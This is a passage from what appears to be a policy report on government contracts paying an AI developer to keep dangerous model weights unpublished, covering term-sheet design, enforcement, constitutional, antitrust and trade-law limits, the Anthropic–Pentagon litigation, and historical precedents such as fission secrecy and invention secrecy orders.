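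If another company buys Tarn, the promise should bind the buyer and its parent, and Tarn should not hand over the weights until both have signed. Bankruptcy is harder to handle, because creditors will want to sell the weights to the highest bidder.

### A date, a test or an equivalent model

The easiest way to end the promise is on a fixed date. Tarn then knows when it can release its older model and can prepare a licence and hosting. But the best open models trailed the closed leader by about four months on Mozilla's average, so a three-year promise could leave Tarn keeping a model closed after open models have overtaken it. The promise could also expire while the model is still more dangerous than any available for download.

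Under a capability test, the promise would end when testers judged the model safe to publish. But a finished model's weights don't change, so testing it again next year would give much the same result, or a worse one if people had found better ways to fine-tune it. The test would have to measure the world's defences, which can improve, for example through repaired software or stocks of vaccine. Tarn could wait for years without knowing when the model would pass.

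Microsoft and OpenAI tried tying a contract to a capability. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a provision that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but a 2023 agreement reportedly defined it as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. Under the October 2025 version, announced by OpenAI (2025), an expert panel had to verify any claim of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to research methods would end upon verification or in 2030, whichever came first. The same announcement allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met "requisite capability criteria" but did not specify the criteria. In April 2026 the companies switched to fixed dates, which they evidently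 found easier to work with than a definition of AGI, even though both had strong reasons to agree on one. Under the new terms, described in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, payments through 2030 are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

The third option ends the promise when someone else publishes an equivalent model. American export law has a procedure for a similar problem. Under BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a company can ask the government to lift a national security control because foreign suppliers already sell something comparable. Officials have four months to decide whether the product is actually obtainable, comes from a non-American source, exists in sufficient quantity and is comparable in quality. The president can keep the control anyway, but must then seek negotiations with the supplying countries' governments.

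An AI contract would need some changes. It should count models from American holdouts as well as foreign ones, and four months is too slow when the whole lead is roughly that long. It should also compare models on the specific danger at issue. Commey points out that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. The Framework for AI Diffusion used a cruder method. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that it exempted any closed model trained with less computing than the most advanced published one. That test takes minutes to apply, but the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to a model's abilities in virology.

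An equivalence clause spares Tarn from guarding an obsolete model, but another company's release could still cost it money. Suppose an equivalent appears after four months. Tarn has earned $20 million and may now publish, but the competitor has taken many of its likely users, so publishing is worth only $90 million. Tarn ends up with $110 million, but would have made $150 million by refusing the offer. Guaranteeing the first year's purchases would raise Tarn's profit from them to $60 million and make up the difference. One holdout's release could also free every company at once, so officials should check each company's model separately.

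The best arrangement is probably a fixed date with an earlier end if testers confirm an equivalent. If the date arrives first, Tarn could give selected defenders hosted access for some months before it publishes. Commey's model shows why the length matters. If defenders finish their preparations at a rate μ, and capable attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, the chance that defenders are ready before both the attackers and the public release at time τ is

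μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95 a year. If defenders need three months on average, μ is 4 a year, and a three-month head start succeeds 57% of the time. Extending the head start to six months raises this to 74%.

### What auditors can see

Anyone can see a model appear on a public hosting site. A renamed or slightly altered copy takes longer to recognise, though testers can compare its weights and behaviour with the original's. Tarn could put a hidden mark in each authorised copy to trace leaks, but a careful thief might remove it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning or editing the weights can strip out built-in mechanisms for labelling a model's output.

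Intent is much harder to check. An auditor can find a draft licence or a hosting contract, but can't establish what Tarn's directors would have done without the money. An auditor can trace private transfers to an affiliate only if Tarn keeps good records. The Framework for AI Diffusion covered parent companies and subsidiaries. It required approved data centre operators to keep records for five years, run a programme against insider threats and obtain a yearly attestation from an outside assessor.

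Outside auditors may soon be in place. In September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed the plan as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the labs would hire external auditors by the end of the month. These auditors could also check access logs and copies of weights. But an auditor that Tarn chooses and pays may be reluctant to upset it, so the government should appoint the auditor for this contract.

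### Remedies when nothing can be undone

If Tarn publishes in breach of the contract, the government could stop future purchases, demand repayment or keep a deposit. The table shows what each response would cost Tarn, in millions of dollars, assuming a repayment of $60 million for each year of the agreement and a deposit of $150 million.

| When Tarn publishes | Future profit lost | Repayment | Deposit lost |
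|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 180 | 0 | 150 |
| After one year | 120 | 60 | 150 |
| After two years | 60 | 120 | 150 |
| Last day | 0 | 180 | 150 |

The threat of losing future benefits weakens as fewer of them remain. That may not matter if publishing also becomes less attractive with time, but suppose Tarn's business fails after two years and its owners think open release could rescue it. They have only $60 million in future benefits left to lose, and a nearly bankrupt company can't repay $120 million. The deposit still deters them because someone else already holds the money.

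Deposits are expensive, though. If Tarn borrows the $150 million at 8%, it pays $36 million in interest over three years, which reduces its benefit to $144 million, so it refuses the offer. If the account earns 4%, the net cost is $18 million and Tarn still accepts. The government could also base the deposit on training costs, which are easier to measure than the gain from publishing. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a version of the bill set fines at 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation after harm and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million, the 30% fine would be $150 million.

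This money can't undo a release, and a dangerous one could do far more than $150 million of damage. Of these remedies, only a court order can stop publication, and it has to be issued before the weights are out. The contract should therefore require Tarn to give 90 days' written notice before publishing any model that testers have not cleared. Officials can't rely on the federal review for that warning, since its exemption for open models may still stand. Whether a court would enforce the promise is a separate legal question, and the notice requirement won't help if Tarn breaks that too.

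The five benefits also differ in how quickly the government can withdraw them. It can stop providing computing time within hours, although Tarn keeps whatever it has already trained. It can cancel future purchases fairly quickly unless agencies depend on the product. An agency can end a faster review by letter, but only Congress can remove relief written into law. Liability protection is also slow to repeal, unless the law makes it end if Tarn publishes the weights. The government can easily stop security help, but doing so is dangerous while Tarn has other models to guard.

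### When the government breaks its promise

Tarn also has reason to doubt the government. Trump revoked Biden's programme for data centres on federal land after six months, and the Framework for AI Diffusion is defunct. Closed developers have also had less predictable dealings with officials. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June, officials decided access customer by customer. By July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Tarn needs approval for each researcher it admits, officials could use those approvals to press for unrelated favours, so the contract should set the conditions for exceptions in advance.

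Open-source users who move to Chinese models during the agreement may not return, so publishing later could earn Tarn less. Suppose a new administration cancels the purchases after a year, when publishing would bring in only $70 million. Tarn gets $130 million in all if the contract then allows it to publish, and $60 million if it must still keep the weights closed. With a 30% chance of cancellation, Tarn's expected return is $165 million if the contract allows publication after cancellation and $144 million if it doesn't, so Tarn would reject a contract without that right.

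Freeing Tarn would solve its problem, but a change of government could then lead to a dangerous model being put online. It would be safer for the government to place $180 million in an independent account at signing. If the government cancelled after one year, Tarn would receive the remaining $120 million and stay bound by the agreement. A later administration could still waste that money, but it could not save any by breaking the agreement.

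### A term sheet for Tarn

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Models | The spring model and any other model from Tarn or its affiliates that testers place above the danger line. |
| Promise | Tarn will not let a copy go where it cannot count, control and delete copies. |
| Exceptions | Hosted access, approved researchers on controlled machines, and locked customer servers that auditors have inspected. |
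| Distilled models | Tarn may publish them after testers find them below the line. |
| Length | Three years from the planned release date. Selected defenders get hosted access for the last six months. |
| Early end | Testers decide within 30 days whether a downloadable model has the same dangerous abilities. If so, Tarn may publish the matching model. |
| Payment | The government buys $200 million of services a year and guarantees the first year. |
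| Money held | Tarn deposits $150 million, which earns interest. The government deposits $180 million, less $60 million for each completed year. |
| Checks | Government-appointed auditors inspect copies and logs every year. Tarn reports leaks within 72 hours. |
| Notice | Tarn gives 90 days' warning before publishing any model that testers have not cleared. |
| Breach | Purchases stop, Tarn loses its deposit, and it repays $60 million for each completed year. |
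| Cancellation | If the government withdraws without a breach, Tarn receives the money set aside and stays bound. |
| Sale | The buyer and its parent sign before receiving any weights. |

### Signs that the agreement is failing

An evaluator could look for these signs well before the three years are up:

- Tarn has no draft licence, hosting contract or other record of a planned release from before the offer. The government may have paid for a decision that Tarn had already made.
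- Equivalent models appear much sooner than expected. Three years of closure cost $5 million of profit a month, but if an equivalent arrives after four months, the guaranteed first year works out at $15 million a month.
- Tarn publishes a series of models that score just under the danger line, and outside researchers push them over it with a little fine-tuning.
- The number of copies on customers' servers keeps growing, or auditors can't account for some of them.
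- Senior staff leave for a new company that soon publishes something very similar.
- Agencies have become so dependent on Tarn's product that officials overlook late audits and missing logs.
- Officials delay payments or approvals while asking Tarn for things that have nothing to do with its weights.

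## Legal limits on paying firms not to publish

The payment a company will accept to keep its weights closed depends partly on what the government could do without its consent. Suppose Tarn sees a 40% chance that Congress will ban open release before the spring without compensating companies. Its expected gain from publishing falls from $150 million to $90 million, and so does the payment it would accept not to publish. If Tarn's lawyers were certain that courts would strike down a ban, that payment would stay at $150 million, but at present they can't be certain either way.

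### Export controls and licensing

The Commerce Department could act fastest, because it already has the power to control exports of sensitive technology. But its regulations generally exclude published material, including software that anyone can download from a public website. The Framework for AI Diffusion kept this exception for open weights. Gomes quotes the department as saying that the benefits of letting companies publish without a licence outweighed the risks for the time being. The department began withdrawing the framework on 13 May 2025.

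The exception is a regulation, so officials could narrow it without Congress. They have done so for some encryption software, which stayed under export control even after its author published it. A similar change could require Tarn to get a licence before posting weights above the danger line. This requirement would be easier to defend than the June letter to Anthropic in one respect, because a foreigner who downloads weights plainly receives an export, while it is less clear that someone who only uses a hosted model does.

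Congress could instead require a licence to publish weights, whether or not they leave the country. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks whether a government could even implement a ban on open-weight models. If weights are speech, requiring a licence before publication would also be a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional.

Courts sometimes allow the government to require approval before publication if the process has safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide quickly, go to court to defend any refusal, and prove that the Constitution did not protect the film. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. For Tarn, that might mean an agency had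 30 days to test a model and then had to persuade a judge if it objected to publication. The government would lose little by accepting these safeguards, and the law would be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights were speech.

### Whether weights are speech

The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to share it. The State Department refused permission under its export rules. Bernstein sued and won in district court, according to a Lawfare article that opposes a general right to distribute weights. The court treated both the source code and an academic paper describing the algorithm as speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before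 a final ruling.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, an appeals court upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the code was speech, but found that the order was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed. Such a restriction has to serve a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Gomes writes that courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to restraints on publishing code, but that claim looks too strong after *Corley*.

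Weights are also harder to defend as speech than Snuffle was. A programmer can learn how source code works by reading it, but nobody can read a trillion numbers. A training process also set those numbers, rather than a person. But researchers do learn from weights by analyzing models' internals, and the numbers come from an enormous body of human writing. Another article in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" and deserve strict scrutiny, though it admits the point is contestable. During the debate over California's SB 1047, several lawyers writing in Lawfare disagreed about the bill's merits but agreed that the First Amendment case against it was "quite weak".

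Much of the writing from 2026 concerns model outputs. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that AI speech is speech, not conduct. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases part of its case on the public's right to information. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) disagrees, arguing that a chatbot's answer expresses neither its maker's thoughts nor its user's. It accepts that courts should review rules on tools that help people speak, but less strictly than rules on speech itself. Trevino and Nikolich's *Securing the Weights* (2026) addresses the weights themselves, where it is hard to separate what is expressive from what is merely functional.

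A court could accept that a model's answers are speech and still let the government restrict the weights that generate them. The most likely standard is probably intermediate scrutiny, which the court applied in *Corley*. Under it, a rule limited to models that testers had found dangerous would have a fair chance of being upheld, but a ban on every large open model would be unlikely to survive.

### When a benefit comes with a condition

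Tarn has no right to a government contract, but under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government generally can't deny someone a benefit for exercising a constitutional right. Otherwise, it could use benefits to obtain what it has no power to command. The doctrine matters here mainly if weights are speech, in which case much depends on how far the contract's condition reaches.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a rule that barred government-funded family planning projects from advising patients about abortion. Clinics could still give that advice in a separate programme with other money, so the majority reasoned that the government had only decided what it was paying for.

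*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) reached the opposite result. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV abroad, but only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition by six votes to two. A group could hardly oppose prostitution in its funded work and stay neutral elsewhere, so the condition also controlled what it said outside that work. The Court distinguished conditions that define a programme from those that use its money to control speech outside it, and admitted that the line was not always clear.

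A person can also make a binding promise not to publish. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to publish nothing about the agency without its approval, then published a book on the fall of Saigon without seeking it. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still made Snepp give up the profits and left in place an order against publishing without approval again.

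Governments can't always enforce a promise of silence they have paid for. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a clause in a police misconduct settlement that barred the claimant, Ashley Overbey, from disparaging the city of Baltimore. The court weighed the public's interest in enforcing the promise against its interest in hearing the speech. Baltimore was protecting itself from embarrassment, which is a much weaker reason than keeping a model that can design pathogens off the internet.

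### Three offers to Tarn

Suppose an agency buys Tarn's spring model and requires Tarn to keep that model closed. The agency is defining what it buys, much as the government did in *Rust*, and Tarn remains free to publish everything else. Courts would very likely accept this requirement, but it also achieves the least because it is so narrow.

A contract that covers all of Tarn's dangerous models reaches far beyond the purchase, so Tarn's lawyers would cite *Alliance for Open Society*. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) relied on that case in a brief opposing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The government could reply that Tarn doesn't have to profess any belief, and that the promise is what the government wants to buy.

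That reply is more convincing if the promise has its own contract and price. When the government gives a software bid extra points, it uses one purchase as leverage over something else, whereas paying $150 million for a promise not to publish looks more like the bargain in *Snepp*. The comparison is imperfect, because Snepp learned the agency's secrets on the job and Tarn built the model itself. Binding Tarn's foreign affiliates carries less legal risk, because the Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even when they are closely tied to American ones.

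*Snepp* also bears on whether a judge would stop Tarn from publishing in breach of the contract. The 90 days' notice in Tarn's term sheet resembles the review that Snepp agreed to, which the Court was willing to enforce. A judge would still want to know that Tarn had signed freely and that the model was dangerous, so the contract should record the payment and the test results.

A liability shield open only to closed firms would apply by statute, without a contract, to any developer that met Congress's conditions. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that denied a property tax exemption to veterans who refused to declare that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. But in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), it let Congress deny a tax benefit to groups that lobby, because Congress has no duty to subsidise lobbying.

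A shield could be lawful or unlawful under these cases, depending on why Congress limited it to closed developers. Congress could point out that a closed developer can watch for misuse and cut it off, so the shield would reward control over a dangerous product. That explanation would be hard to believe if the shield also required developers to keep harmless models closed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

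The most important recent case on what a government may demand from an AI supplier concerned the Defense Department's use of Anthropic's model, Claude. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 it asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

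The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

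Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures. The post *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces part of her decision, in which she called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 8 April a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute, a 2018 law on supply chain security. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the panel's reasoning, which weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judges managing military technology during a war. The panel had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful.

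On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, in which it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government no longer argued that Anthropic could tamper with a model already running on military systems, and it conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than other companies'. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond beforehand.

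Lin distinguished between the government acting as a customer and as a sovereign. Courts give officials more freedom when they act as a customer by ending a contract or refusing to award one. Barring a company from all federal work and telling other businesses to shun it goes well beyond a customer's choice. Lin added that the measures would fail even under the looser test for customers, but accepted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

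On 25 September the Washington appeals panel voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department will keep needing new versions. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other, narrower statute.

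On speech, the majority disagreed with Lin about what had caused the designation. In the part of the opinion reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only after the company refused a contract term. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had similarly argued in March that punishing a company for refusing to be complicit is not automatically punishing speech. But it also took Trump's and Hegseth's insults as evidence that speech was part of the motive.

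Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against the March order was on hold pending the Washington ruling. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* expected an appeal against the August judgment too. Only one of the two designations remains in force for now.

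Both courts accepted that an agency may decline to buy from a company that refuses its terms. An agency could therefore probably insist on a no-release term and buy elsewhere if Tarn refused, at least if the term was constitutional. It could not then blacklist Tarn across the government under Lin's reasoning, though the Washington majority's reasoning might allow broader action if Tarn's refusal created a risk that the 2018 law covers. Neither court had to decide whether a government may pay a company not to publish its weights.

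The case also makes a government offer harder to trust. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, gave a similar warning about whichever supplier replaced Anthropic. If Tarn expects a designation for declining an offer, it isn't free to decline. Tarn could also argue later that it never gave up its rights voluntarily, which would make its promise harder to enforce. The Pentagon could help by stating in the offer that it will not hold a refusal against Tarn in any other dealings.

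### Promises that companies make to each other

The public gains most when the last few developers agree to keep their weights closed, so a government might want them all to make a joint commitment. Antitrust law makes that risky because competitors who agree to keep a product off the market are limiting output, which courts often condemn as readily as price fixing.

A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust liability if they agree to withhold weights. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies have a somewhat better argument, because they would still compete to sell access and would withhold only a few models from download. A court might weigh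 that case by case. But a startup that had relied on free weights could sue under antitrust law and, if it won, collect three times its losses.

Encouragement from officials is no defence either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus petrol to support its price, and they pointed out that federal officials had known and approved. The Court held that only Congress could have authorised the scheme.

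Separate contracts between each company and the government are much safer, provided that the companies don't coordinate with each other. A clause under which Tarn's promise takes effect only once Cairn has signed would reassure Tarn, but a plaintiff could argue that the two companies had made a deal with each other through the government. The early-end clause in Tarn's term sheet gives some of the same reassurance with less risk, because it depends on what others publish rather than on what they have promised.

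The bill from Senators Schiff and Banks would exempt some joint limits on release, and the sharing of threat information, from antitrust law. If it doesn't pass, the government could try section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which is separate from the powers Hegseth threatened to use. Section 708 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Federal officials attend the meetings and keep records, and an agreement lasts up to five years. Companies that follow it have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

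Officials have mostly used such agreements to produce or distribute more of something. An agreement to publish less would be new, although the phrase "national defence" might be broad enough to cover it. The attorney general's finding looks like the harder step, because it would be difficult to justify if separate contracts could keep the same models closed with less harm. It would be easier to justify if officials had already tried separate contracts and each company had refused to go first. The section doesn't protect against constitutional claims or bind foreign competition authorities.

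### European aid and international trade rules

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, suggests that a fight like Anthropic's could not happen the same way in Europe. An offer to keep weights closed would also face different obstacles there. EU law restricts state aid, meaning an advantage that a member state gives selected businesses from public resources and that could distort competition and trade within the EU. If France paid Mistral to keep its weights closed, the payment would almost certainly count as state aid. France would have to notify the European Commission and wait for approval before paying. Otherwise, Mistral might have to repay the money with interest. Governments can give a company up to €300,000 over three years without seeking approval, but that is far too little to matter here.

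The Commission can approve aid for purposes such as research or major European projects, but it generally requires an "incentive effect", meaning that the recipient must do something it would not have done without the money. A European version of Alder, which would have kept its weights closed anyway, should fail this test. Britain's subsidy rules contain a similar principle. European governments would therefore have to collect evidence about a company's plans before paying it, a step an American agency could skip.

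Some of the other benefits fall outside these rules. A government that buys services it needs at the market price gives the seller no advantage. A cap on liability might also fall outside them. In *PreussenElektra* (2001), the EU's top court held that a German law forcing electricity companies to buy renewable power at high prices was not state aid, because no public money was involved. The same reasoning could apply to a liability cap, because victims pay for it rather than the state. Government-backed insurance would probably count as aid, even though it treats victims better.

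Purchasing preferences also have to comply with the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members include the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan. For the contracts it covers, each member must treat the others' suppliers like its own and may set only those conditions for bidding that are essential to show a bidder can do the work. A promise not to publish the weights of models the agency isn't buying doesn't show that, so an American rule that excluded Mistral for publishing weights would be open to challenge. Members can make exceptions for purchases that are indispensable to national security, but the Pentagon could make that argument more easily than an agency buying a chatbot to answer tax questions.

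The WTO's main subsidy rules apply to goods. Access to a model over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO has few rules on subsidising services, so giving a closed developer free computing would probably not break them. Enforcement between governments is also weak, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019. A company that lost a contract over its open weights would do better to challenge the award through the buying country's own procedures, which the procurement agreement requires its members to provide.

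## Earlier arrangements to hold back publication

There is no record of a government paying an AI company to keep weights closed, so the nearest evidence comes from earlier attempts to prevent publication of dangerous work. Nuclear physicists, cryptographers and flu researchers have all been asked not to publish, and the US Patent Office can order inventors to keep their inventions secret.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

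Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had escaped the Nazis, spent years looking for a nuclear chain reaction and worrying about what it could do. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard's British colleagues thought the reaction wouldn't work and that secrecy was alien to science.

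In December 1938, researchers in Germany split uranium atoms. A chain reaction would be possible only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Two groups were looking for those neutrons, one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris and one at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard worked alongside Enrico Fermi. When Szilard proposed secrecy, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard wrote to Joliot anyway, saying that a request to withhold results might follow by cable. No cable had arrived weeks later, when Joliot's team published its finding in March that fission released neutrons.

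The number of neutrons was still unpublished, and Szilard tried again. By early April Fermi had reluctantly agreed to hold back the Columbia papers. A Washington laboratory had promised to cooperate, two leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr had agreed to it despite doubting it would work. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

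Joliot refused to join the pact. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The team also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, and a mistaken American news report had made it look as if the secret was already out. On 7 April the team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and the Columbia papers were also published. According to Weart, the French estimate prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

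Szilard later asked an American government committee to consider paying young physicists who held back papers, since they were giving up a chance to make their names. The payment would have been close to an inducement in the sense used here, but the committee did not act on the request. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

In 1940, physicists in the United States were starting to withhold fission research. Szilard held back a paper on how to build a reactor, and a senior colleague pressed Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon would work well inside one. German physicists got that measurement wrong and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. In June, two Berkeley physicists published a step towards making plutonium without realising its connection to bombs. Protests over their paper helped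 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was persuading journal editors to send uranium papers to a review committee. Withheld papers would eventually be published with their original date and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks, Breit's committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, although it had no legal power.

The war probably did more than Breit's terms to bring this about, because German troops were overrunning France at the time. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

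Outsiders could see that papers were missing. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was open. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start building one too. Ptak quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's head, as similarly recalling that the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery had helped convince the Soviets.

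The missing papers that Flerov noticed were only one of the clues the Soviets had. More than a year earlier, a Soviet physicist had proposed military uses of atomic energy to the defence commissar, citing recent research papers (Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Moscow also had spies, whose work *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* describes. It recalled Flerov from the front only after intelligence had confirmed his suspicion.

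### Cryptography papers and the National Security Agency

In 1977 an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote to an engineering society, giving only his home address, to warn that papers at its next conference might break export law. The NSA's director later denied any attempt at suppression. The conference went ahead and included work on public-key cryptography by Martin Hellman and others at Stanford, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Months later the Patent Office imposed secrecy on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, but backed down after protests.

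*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the compromise that followed. A study group of academics and the NSA's top lawyer rejected compulsory review, partly because the group could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed that authors send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or delays, and an author who objected could appeal to a five-member committee. Authors and journals could ignore the result. Davida, the study group's only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

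By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It raised security concerns about two and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction.

Authors received nothing for taking part, though the agency began funding some open research that year. The National Science Foundation came closer to paying for restraint. When it approved a grant to the cryptographer Leonard Adleman in December 1980, it required him to hold back for up to 60 days any results that might need classifying, while officials reviewed them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same wording for a colleague, Ronald Rivest, and negotiated a different version. The voluntary scheme also had some pressure behind it. The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982) noted that Admiral Bobby Inman, who had led the NSA, had twice told scientists that the government might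 impose restraint if they didn't practise it.

A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, soon judged the scheme a failure. The NSA had foreseen part of the problem. As private companies took an interest and more researchers entered the field, someone was more likely to publish a breakthrough before the agency had read it. In 1989 Xerox, a large government contractor, withheld a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. A reviewer passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it online. The agency had influence over Xerox but not over Gilmore, who had promised nothing and pointed out that no law let the government suppress the paper.

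### The Invention Secrecy Act

A patent gives an inventor exclusive use of an invention for some years in exchange for publishing how it works. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must withhold a patent and order that the application be kept secret if a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. An inventor who ignores the order can go to prison. Each order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely.

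The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports that 6,471 secrecy orders were in force at the end of September 2024. In the previous twelve months, the Patent Office issued 356 new orders and withdrew 40. Most orders cover inventions the government made or paid for. Over five years, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders, about 11%. The mildest kind of order bars exports but lets the owner disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes (Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*). This is a little like selling access to a closed model.

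The Act lets inventors claim compensation for the damage an order does, but few have collected any. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, or roughly one for every thousand orders. The department had settled eight and denied ten, one had gone to Congress as a private bill, and ten were still pending or in court. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real", and *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) repeats that judgment. There is no reliable success rate for recent decades. In 1980, neither the Patent Office nor the board that coordinated military requests for secrecy kept track of payments.

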